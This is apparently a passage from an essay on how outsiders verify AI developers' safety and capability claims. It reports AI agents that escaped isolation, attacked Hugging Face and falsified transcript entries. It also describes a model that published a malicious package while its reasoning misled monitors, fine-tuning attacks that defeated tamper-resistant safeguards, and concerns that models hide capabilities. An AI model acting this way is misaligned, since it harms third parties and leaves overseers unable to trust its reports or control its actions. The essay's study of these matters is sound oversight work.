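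Few reviewers have time to read every rollout, but a random sample lets them put an upper limit on the share that is likely to be faulty. If a share f of the rollouts is faulty, the chance that n randomly drawn rollouts contain no fault is (1 − f)^n. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A reviewer who draws 300 rollouts at random and finds no faults can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are faulty.

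A much smaller sample can be enough to support a safety conclusion. Suppose the model made ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks and succeeded in 410 of the 1,000 attempts. For the correct score to be 60%, at least 190 of the 590 failures would have to be successes that a refusal, a crash or a scoring mistake had hidden. If a reviewer checks 60 failures at random and all are genuine, then probably fewer than 5% of the 590 failures, or about 30, are false, and the correct score is at most about 44%.

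This assumes that the reviewer recognises a fault when reading one, and the journal trials give reason to doubt that. If the reviewer notices only 30% of the faults in the sample, the limit becomes 3/(0.3 × 60), or about 17%, and the score could be as high as 51, which is still below 60. So reading 60 failures and finding no faults would be strong evidence against a large measurement error.

The rule holds only if the reviewer draws the sample, and does so from a complete list of rollouts. If the developer picks the rollouts, even just to show clear examples, the reviewer can't put any limit on the fault rate among the rest, however many of the chosen ones are clean. The sampled rollouts also have to be independent, since one broken task can spoil all ten attempts at it. Reading all ten attempts at each of six tasks is therefore closer to a sample of six than of 60.

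### Six days with OpenAI's transcripts

In August 2026, outsiders tried to reconstruct a complicated event almost entirely from logs. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

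Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, studying what the agents had done and why. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits to run AI models that helped with the analysis. That amount alone is in the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance.

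The incident shows why reviewers need the rollouts to check a score on such tasks, even though these reviewers were not checking a capability score and an agent's motives are harder to establish than whether its solution works. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. A model that scored 41 out of 100 on a set like that would have solved between 59% and 68% of the tasks that could be solved that way. Agents had also found a way to produce the hidden text that counts as proof of success without solving the task as intended, and METR understands that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it.

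OpenAI chose the first transcripts, about 285, by searching for keywords connected with the break-in. This is a sensible way to find the attackers, but reviewers can't tell from the results how much the search missed. OpenAI had also given the reviewers a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the transcripts included the author of only three of those.

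OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack, which led to an estimate that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had preferred to go ahead with the limited set because assembling a complete one would take substantially longer. It now invited the reviewers back and gave them another 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

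In another sample of 100 messages, the reviewers found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. METR concluded that the agents in the new set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it, because many of them had gaps or ended early. With a sample of 100, the 93% figure could be off by about five points either way, but the improvement from 30% is far too large to be chance.

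The wider set also changed the findings. From the first set, the reviewers could not tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been, and they mistook one agent's name, which kept appearing in the messages, for a phase of a project. On the third visit, METR also learned that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests.

Someone reviewing a capability study could use the same method if there were a separate record to check against. Reviewers will rarely have a message board, but the cluster's list of jobs might serve instead, because they could pick jobs at random and ask for the rollouts each one produced.

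The reviewers had nearly complete transcripts, but they could not query the internal research model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers therefore could not change a detail and see whether the model would act differently.

The reviewers were also limited by their dependence on AI analysts. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. The reviewers also relied on these analysts' searches to trace messages to their authors, so the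 coverage estimates depend on the analysts too.

METR also found that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and described one plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. Still, people could not have read that much material in six days. Checking a capability score should be easier to delegate, because a person can usually confirm in a minute whether a program crashed or a model refused.

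Readers of the public report have to take more on trust than the reviewers did. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Redactions can be much more extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

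### The transcripts that Anthropic's first scan missed

The OpenAI incident led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records for cases where a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. On July 30, it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three such cases.

That search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic said in September that its staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The prospect of an outside review led the company to look at its records again before METR had read anything, though it might eventually have found the gap anyway.

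Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but four is so few that a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find them all about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so an incident of an unfamiliar kind might be harder to find. And if the first scan wrongly set a transcript aside, Claude never read it. Reading a random sample of the 98% that the scan discarded would give some idea of how often that happened.

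However, random sampling could not have replaced the search. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, and a reviewer who drew 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Sampling is good for putting an upper limit on how common a fault is, but finding a rare one takes a search of every run. A capability review may need both, because a single genuine success at a very dangerous task could matter more than the average score.

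Anthropic also changed its interpretation of transcripts it had already read. In July, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on Claude's reasoning, where Claude had repeatedly written that they were. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

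Experiments with Claude Mythos 5 had changed Anthropic's mind. In the most serious incident, the model published a malicious software package on the real internet. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to the plan, to make the surroundings look more real, and let the model continue. The share of continuations that mentioned the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route.

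Reading the run would not have revealed this, and an AI reader might have been misled. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. METR had seen a similar weakness in its analysts. For a capability estimate, the corresponding mistake would be to accept a model's explanation of why it failed. If the model gives up and writes that a task is impossible, the reviewer should check whether it is.

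### Proving that the records are genuine

The reviewers at OpenAI and the staff at Anthropic could assume that their transcripts came from the models named on them. Outsiders who have less reason to trust a developer can ask it to commit to its records in advance. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. Before the experiment, the developer would publish hashes of the model's weights, the tasks and the scoring program. It would then publish a numbered hash of each rollout as the rollout finished, so that a deleted rollout would leave a gap in the numbering and an altered one would not match its hash.

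A hash could also have addressed part of METR's complaint about gpt-oss. If OpenAI had published a hash of its undisclosed biology thresholds beforehand, it could have kept them secret and still proved later that it had not changed them. Adding random text to the thresholds before hashing would have prevented anyone from finding them by testing guesses.

A commitment prevents a developer from changing a record later without detection, but it does not show that the record is true. A developer could commit to rollouts from the wrong model, or commit to five experiments and reveal only the one it liked best. Declaring the number of experiments in advance prevents such selective reporting, provided that the developer runs no others in secret.

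To test whether the rollouts came from the claimed model, a reviewer can pick some at random after the developer has committed to all of them. The reviewer then feeds the recorded text back into the model and checks whether its internal calculations match those of the original run. Running the task again would seldom produce the same text, because models generate words partly by chance and machines differ slightly in their arithmetic. *TOPLOC* describes a method of this kind, which saves small fingerprints of the calculations as the model generates text, so that someone else can check them later with a fraction of the original computation. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, working with LambdaClass, has developed CommitLLM, a similar commit-and-audit system for open-weight models that lets the provider keep using its ordinary hardware.

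By the same sampling rule, if 60 randomly chosen rollouts all match, probably fewer than 5% of all the rollouts came from a different model. But this check requires running the model. A reviewer would have needed supervised access to the versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI withheld, and nobody can run a deactivated model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

A cryptographic proof lets someone verify rollouts without having access to the model or running it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation, however. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a paper from March 2026, notes that existing proof systems could take hundreds of seconds per query for models with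 billions of weights, and proposes a lighter protocol. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the computation of running the model normally. Proving 60 of the 1,000 rollouts in the example would therefore take as much computation as running 4,200 to 5,700 rollouts, several times the whole test.

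These methods all concern which model answered. They do not establish how the developer trained it, which matters more for a worst-case estimate. *Proof-of-Learning* (Hengrui Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check the training. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with the data used in between. A checker repeats the training for some of these intervals and sees whether the results come close to the next saved weights. This takes much less compute than a full replication, and a developer that had departed from its written recipe would risk discovery.

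The checker can require only a close match, because results differ slightly between machines. Other researchers soon showed that a cheat could exploit this tolerance to forge a training record with less computation than the training would have taken. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). These caught all the attacks published by then, in experiments on models far smaller than gpt-oss. Malicious fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model's own attempts become its training data. The checker would have to confirm both that those attempts were genuine and that the developer had trained on them correctly.

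Even a sound proof of training would cover only the run that the developer chose to prove. To show that it had not trained stronger versions and set them aside, the developer would have to account for all the computing time it used during the weeks of training, which would reveal much about its other work.

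## What independent attempts and partial reruns have found

Records can't show what other training would have achieved, so somebody has to try that training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI argued that having outsiders do this would not be useful, because few have the necessary infrastructure and expertise, and their attempts would probably have fallen short of the worst case.

### How good an outside attempt has to be

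OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a typical outside team. If the developer's model solved 41 of 100 tasks, as in the earlier example, a score of 35 from a team with weaker tools would add little. But outside attempts would be useful if just one team beat the developer's score, perhaps with an idea that needs little computing power, even if most teams scored lower.

Suppose that outside teams score 35 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points because they try different things. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one team has about a 0.6% chance of reaching a threshold of 60, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent teams reaches it is about 12%. For a threshold of 45, these chances are 16% and 97%.

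The argument is therefore weaker for a model close to its threshold, as gpt-oss may have been in biology, where it performed nearly as well as o3. The argument also depends on how much outside results vary, and the 10 points are an assumption. Some evidence about this variation comes from models small enough for outsiders to train.

### Two safeguards that failed when outsiders tried again

Some researchers give open-weight models safeguards that are meant to survive fine-tuning. They support their claims much as a developer supports a worst-case estimate, by trying a number of attacks, finding that most or all fail, and concluding that real attackers would fail too. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two of these claims, starting from the original researchers' models, code and attacks.

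The first safeguard, RepNoise, scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material. Its developers, Domenic Rosati and colleagues, reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR, aims to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and to prevent relearning. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), describing it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. They measured success with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous science on which guessing scores 25%.

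| Change in the new test | Safeguard | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples in random order, five runs | RepNoise | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | At two of three training settings, the worst run was about as harmful as an unprotected model |
| Different random seeds, five runs | TAR | About 25% to 45% correct after three attacks | Over 60% in the best run of each attack |
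| Different question format and way of reading answers, no attack | TAR, first version | About 25% correct | Over 45% correct |

The RepNoise result shows how a faithful replication can mislead. The original code fed the training examples to the model in the same order every time, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues kept that order, they reproduced the published result. Other teams could have confirmed that result repeatedly without discovering that the safeguard often failed when the order changed.

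For TAR, too, the published scores fell within the range of the five new runs. Those scores were real results, but other runs of the same attacks did much better. If an attack works in one run in five, a team that runs it once will miss it 80% of the time, and a team that runs it five times will still miss it about a third of the time.

Other small changes helped the attacks. Widely used training software was more reliable than the original authors' own, and slightly different training settings made an attack on TAR succeed consistently. Fine-tuning on harmless data restored much of the suppressed ability in both models. Qi and colleagues concluded that the safeguards may not have removed the information at all.

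A reviewer could have found one of the problems without running any experiments. The TAR paper reported that one type of fine-tuning largely broke the safeguard, but that type accounted for only two of its 28 attacks, and the main table gave the average of all 28. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 60%, the average is 27.5%, which looks close to guessing even though an attacker would use one of the two that work.

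Equally large swings are unlikely in gpt-oss. Qi and colleagues attribute part of TAR's apparent strength to instability at the start of fine-tuning, which spoiled some of the attacks, and gpt-oss had no safeguard like TAR. Still, Wallace and colleagues describe only one biology training run. Their margins of error probably reflect the choice of questions rather than differences between training runs, so readers can't tell how much of the result was luck.

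Other safeguards have also done worse when outsiders tested them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards' creators often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best safeguards in outside tests withstand only several hundred training steps. A step is one update of the model's weights and usually covers many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples is only about 310 steps, so part of this gap may come from the units. But *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that simple attacks without training raised attack success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

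The claim in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the TAR paper, also became more modest. Qi and colleagues describe it as resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the published abstract refers to hundreds.

### What outsiders recovered from a filtered biology model

The models in those tests had learned the hazardous material before anyone tried to suppress it. A developer can instead remove such material from the training data, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss. An attacker then has to teach the model something it may never have learned, which should be harder.

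Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested this on Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses very poorly, and researchers had previously taken this as evidence that it had learned little about them.

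Fine-tuning quickly restored part of the missing ability. After fine-tuning on some species in a genus (a group of closely related species), the model predicted the sequences of a species it had not been trained on about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. The fine-tuning took 50 steps and less than an hour on one GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI models.

The improvement mostly did not carry over to more distant viruses. When Wei and colleagues held out a whole genus from one virus family, 1,000 steps reduced a measure of the model's prediction error by about 20%, but the error remained higher than on harmless DNA. In another family, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker would therefore need data on viruses quite close to the one of interest.

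Fine-tuning also improved the model's predictions of what mutations do. Their average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of GPU time, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses.

Wei and colleagues then got nearly the same correlation, 0.159, without fine-tuning Evo 2. They used a probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity, and concluded that the knowledge was already there despite the filtering. This is partly right, but a probe also learns from the examples used to fit it. The same method scored about 0.10 on Llama 3.1, a text model with no training on genetic sequences, so roughly two-thirds of the probe's score may have little to do with what Evo 2 learned about genomes. Evo 2's advantage was larger for predicting how deadly influenza strains are to mice, with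 a correlation of 0.46 compared with about 0.26 for Llama.

Evo 2 still wasn't a practical weapon. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe correlations of around 0.2 for mutations as far too low for reliable malicious use. The study shows that a poor score doesn't imply missing knowledge, but not that the model could cross a threshold for serious danger. In the running example, outsiders would have raised the score from 5 to 20, still below the threshold of 60.

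### A safety claim that survived a long attack

Models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning much better in one study. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still substantially resisted learning the material. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give them this knowledge either, although it quickly undid a safeguard added after training.

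A failed attack is more informative when it was a serious attempt. O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack in *Deep Ignorance* with those in ten earlier papers that tried to extract hazardous biology knowledge from language models with at least a billion weights. The longest run in each earlier paper ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. Step counts can mislead, because the 3,000-step attack used one example per step, while Qi and colleagues used up to 64 examples per step for 1,000 steps and so processed about 20 times as many examples. The *Deep Ignorance* attack processed about 160,000 examples, counting repeats.

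OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss can't be placed on this scale. O'Brien and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues described extensive fine-tuning but did not publish the total number of examples, the number per step or the number of steps. With those figures, outsiders could at least have compared OpenAI's effort with that of others.

The safety claim in *Deep Ignorance* also has limits. The filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a person who has already found the right passage may gain little from the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.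 The researchers expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

They were also attacking their own safeguard, and outsiders who test such claims have tended to find less protection than was claimed. Outsiders can test this claim because the code and models are public.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, which also casts doubt on one of the TAR results. The first version of TAR may have had its score rise above 45% partly through clues in the answers rather than hazardous knowledge. The scores over 60% are harder to explain that way.

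Outsiders have succeeded with the least effort where the model already had the ability or had learned something close to it. Attacks took more effort and achieved less where the model seems to have lacked the knowledge. This makes OpenAI's argument about gpt-oss more convincing than the failures of RepNoise and TAR alone would suggest, because OpenAI had already made the easiest gain itself by removing the refusals.

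The argument seems stronger for biology than for cybersecurity. The skill that held gpt-oss back in biology was troubleshooting experiments, and a team would probably need a lot of good data to improve it much. In cybersecurity, a small team might fix some of the model's failures with a better harness. But Wallace and colleagues considered existing models well below High in cybersecurity, so an improvement would have to be large to change the conclusion.

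### Outside attempts on gpt-oss

Anyone can download gpt-oss and try to beat OpenAI's scores, but since August 2025 no one outside OpenAI appears to have published a comparable attempt to raise gpt-oss's biology or cybersecurity capability. A small attempt could easily have gone unnoticed.

The lack of published attempts is only weak evidence that OpenAI's estimate was right, because a criminal who succeeded would keep quiet and a responsible researcher might tell only OpenAI or a government. Many people modify open models. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and that thousands of open-weight text models have versions altered to disable their safeguards. But removing refusals takes little effort and doesn't reveal how capable the model could become with specialised training.

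Outsiders now have better tools for basic tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) presents open-source software for measuring what open-weight models can do once their safeguards are removed. It argues that such tests are needed because public documents give little sign that leading developers run them rigorously. Casper and colleagues welcome such toolkits but write that none yet covers the full range of ways to alter a model.

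Matching OpenAI's effort would be much more expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 330,000 hours, over 10,000 times the 29 hours Wei and colleagues needed for their mutation result. OpenAI's model also has about 17 times as many weights. OpenAI is plainly right that few outsiders could repeat its experiment. An outside team would probably have started with the cheaper methods that OpenAI tried briefly in cybersecurity, but might have spent more time on them.

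### Scoring the developer's model, or directing its training

If outsiders can't afford the training, they can score the developer's fine-tuned model, as SecureBio did with gpt-oss. The main costs are staff time and running the model. Rescoring catches mistakes in the developer's scoring software and test choices that happen to favour the developer's conclusion. The TAR result shows how much measurement can matter, because changing the question format and the way answers were read raised the score by about 20 points with the same weights.

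The weakness of this design is that every outside score depends on the developer's training, so a poor training recipe would affect them all. Outsiders can reduce the risk of receiving an unusually weak version by asking for versions from different runs, or from different points in one run, and choosing which to score.

Outside testers will learn more if they can also alter the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* points out that tests that only prompt a model give a lower bound on its worst behaviour. A developer could let outsiders continue the fine-tuning on its own systems without handing over the dangerous weights. OpenAI already gives some outside testers secure access to versions of its closed models with fewer safeguards, and lets some of them read the models' reasoning.

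Confidentiality terms can also limit what outsiders publish. OpenAI's sample contract terms count the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so outsiders would need its written approval to publish results from the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss. The terms make an exception for noncommercial research on publicly available versions. Outsiders with the most useful access may therefore be less free to report their findings than those who study the public versions.

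In a more ambitious design, outsiders decide what training to try and the developer runs it. This addresses OpenAI's infrastructure argument, since the outsiders don't need their own computing cluster. The gpt-oss review included an early form of this design when METR asked for training data that resembled ProtocolQA and OpenAI added some. A fuller version would give outsiders a share of the computing budget and let them choose the data, the training settings and the number of repeats. It could reveal a weak training recipe, which scoring the finished model can't do.

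One round of suggestions is unlikely to be enough. Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack on TAR by looking at how training went wrong, working out a probable reason and changing the settings. METR and the other reviewers could not do this with gpt-oss because they made their recommendations before OpenAI ran the final experiments. Outsiders who direct training need to see each run's logs before they design the next run, and 14 business days would leave little time for that.

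The developer also pays for every extra run. If one run costs a million dollars, five with different random seeds cost five million, so outsiders would probably have to use shorter runs to measure variation. They would also have to trust the developer to carry out their instructions properly. Keeping some test tasks secret until training is over would prevent the developer from training on them, but it would not show whether the developer had made a full effort.

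### Using a smaller model or another laboratory

Outsiders could also repeat the whole procedure, including training, on a smaller model, such as the 21-billion-weight version of gpt-oss. Reinforcement learning on that model would still cost far more than the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, but a well-funded group could probably afford it.

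Such a rerun could reveal steps missing from the written recipe and large differences between runs. To catch mistakes in the developer's own training, outsiders would also need the developer's result for the small model to compare with their own. OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to do this. Wallace and colleagues shared only high-level details of their method, partly to avoid helping attackers, and some of their training data is private. A confidentiality agreement could solve both problems.

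The greater difficulty is that a small model's score can't be used to infer what the large one would score. Some training methods may work only on a model that is already fairly capable, so a method that fails on a model with 21 billion weights might succeed on one with 117 billion. The small model is more useful for comparing methods. If an outside method beats the developer's by ten points on the small model, the developer has a good reason to try it on the large one.

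A government institute or a rival laboratory could instead repeat the experiment at full size. This would catch the widest range of errors, from faulty software to an unlucky run, and a team that also tried its own methods could discover that the original recipe was weak. It would also be the most expensive option and might cost as much as the original experiment.

Governments have some of the necessary experience. *Deep Ignorance* had ten authors, seven of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and the team ran its attacks on Isambard, a British research cluster. It is less clear whether a government institute could match a leading developer's reinforcement learning on a model as large as gpt-oss. An institute could handle dangerous results more safely than a university, but the public might then learn only its conclusion.

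Rival laboratories already have the infrastructure, as OpenAI's argument implies. A developer might be reluctant to share a model with a competitor, but it gives up little by sharing open weights a few weeks before everyone can download them. The real trade secrets are in the training system, and the rival could use its own. The result would be an independent attempt, which is more useful than a replication for finding a score above 41.

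A rival testing a developer's model may want to show that it is dangerous, but a false alarm would be fairly easy to expose. If the rival reports a high score, such as 63, it can hand over the version it trained, and the developer or an institute can check the score at modest cost. A low score is harder to trust, because the rival may have held back its best methods, either to protect them or in the hope that its own model will be tested just as gently.

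## What reviewers conclude when they are given more access

Few outsiders will ever be able to retrain a developer's model, but some have received a growing share of a developer's internal evidence. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since October 2025, with access ranging from the text of one report to eleven weeks of internal data and interviews. These reviews give some idea of what difference extra access makes.

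These reports assess risk more broadly than a worst-case capability estimate does. Anthropic argues in them that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because of how the models behave and how closely the company monitors them. The sections METR reviewed mostly concern models that Anthropic controls, not models that an attacker has retrained. But the conclusions depend on capability claims, such as that a model cannot yet do research by itself or is not hiding what it can do. Those claims are the closest match to a developer's statement that its model solved only 41 of 100 tasks.

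The comparison can't isolate the effect of access, because the models and the subjects changed too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the company also revised its threshold for automated AI research between reports.

### Reviews that relied on good faith

The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic gave METR complete and redacted drafts of the report, along with other materials. A reviewer with both drafts can tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion.

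METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A developer can leave an unfavourable run out of even an unredacted report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received the unredacted report and other materials. It found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

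### The survey with a missing answer

METR was much more critical of another section, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this partly on an internal survey about how staff used Opus 4.6.

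In its review, published in May, METR reported that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative. It also objected more broadly to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options, and question framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

To see how much these faults can matter, suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and reports that all ten said no. The 95% upper limit on the share of all its researchers who would say yes is then 26%. If only nine people answered, the limit is 28%, and if the tenth would have said yes, it is 39%. The miscount could therefore be trivial or fairly serious, but even ten correctly counted noes would only weakly support a risk rating of "very low". A survey of the whole staff would still measure only their opinions.

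METR probably found the miscount in the non-public materials that Anthropic shared, since a reported total doesn't show that one answer was blank. If so, the discovery was a small reanalysis. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, and that this acceleration could add to the danger. Any careful reader of the public report could have noticed this gap without seeing any data.

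METR wrote that it would likely disagree with the report's conclusion if it relied on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research required in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

The review showed that the argument for the claim was weak, but separate measurement supported the claim itself. METR could go further than reviewing the argument because it also tests models. Reviewers with no measurements of their own could only have concluded that the claim was unproven, which Anthropic's critics and defenders could each have read as support for their own view. Similarly, reviewers of the model that solved 41 tasks might show that the developer had no good reason to believe it was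 below 60, but they would still not know whether it was.

The extra evidence also has limits. METR's tests, like all such tests, give only a lower bound, although a model that falls far short of automating a field is less likely to have enough undetected capability to close the gap. The lack of public reports is informative because many people used Opus 4.6 and some would have wanted to announce such a success. But that evidence builds up only after release, which is too late for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

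METR published its original review of the report it received and an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. It recommends reading the original. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Because both versions are public, readers can see what changed after the review. For gpt-oss, by contrast, METR had to remove its description of how OpenAI's draft differed from the published paper.

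### A review based on the report alone

METR had less material to review in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight.

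The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The argument therefore depends mostly on a claim about capabilities. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that they have but do not show. The limitations it lists include the possibility that these abilities are stronger than it believes, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

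This reasoning is somewhat circular, because limited ability is a good reason to expect little harm from a misaligned model, but a misaligned model may also have a motive to hide its ability. The capability estimate is therefore least reliable when the model is misaligned, which is when the estimate matters most. Public use reduces this worry, since the model would have to hide its ability from many people and on tasks where success is useful. It helps less with models that Anthropic has not released, some of which the August report covers.

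Jurkovic and colleagues could not settle this by reading. Someone would have to try to draw out the hidden ability, for instance by fine-tuning the model on tasks it seems unable to do. In May, METR had its own test results to weigh against Anthropic's weak argument. This time the reviewers had none, and they ended with a best guess.

Even so, the internal report was more useful than the public one. It contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reviewer who saw only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

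### Eleven weeks of data and interviews

METR had much deeper access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers who could explain the numbers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the results. This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It could therefore reanalyse Anthropic's measurements, but it did not rerun the tests.

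Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. Access to the data did not remove this uncertainty, just as it had not settled the deworming dispute.

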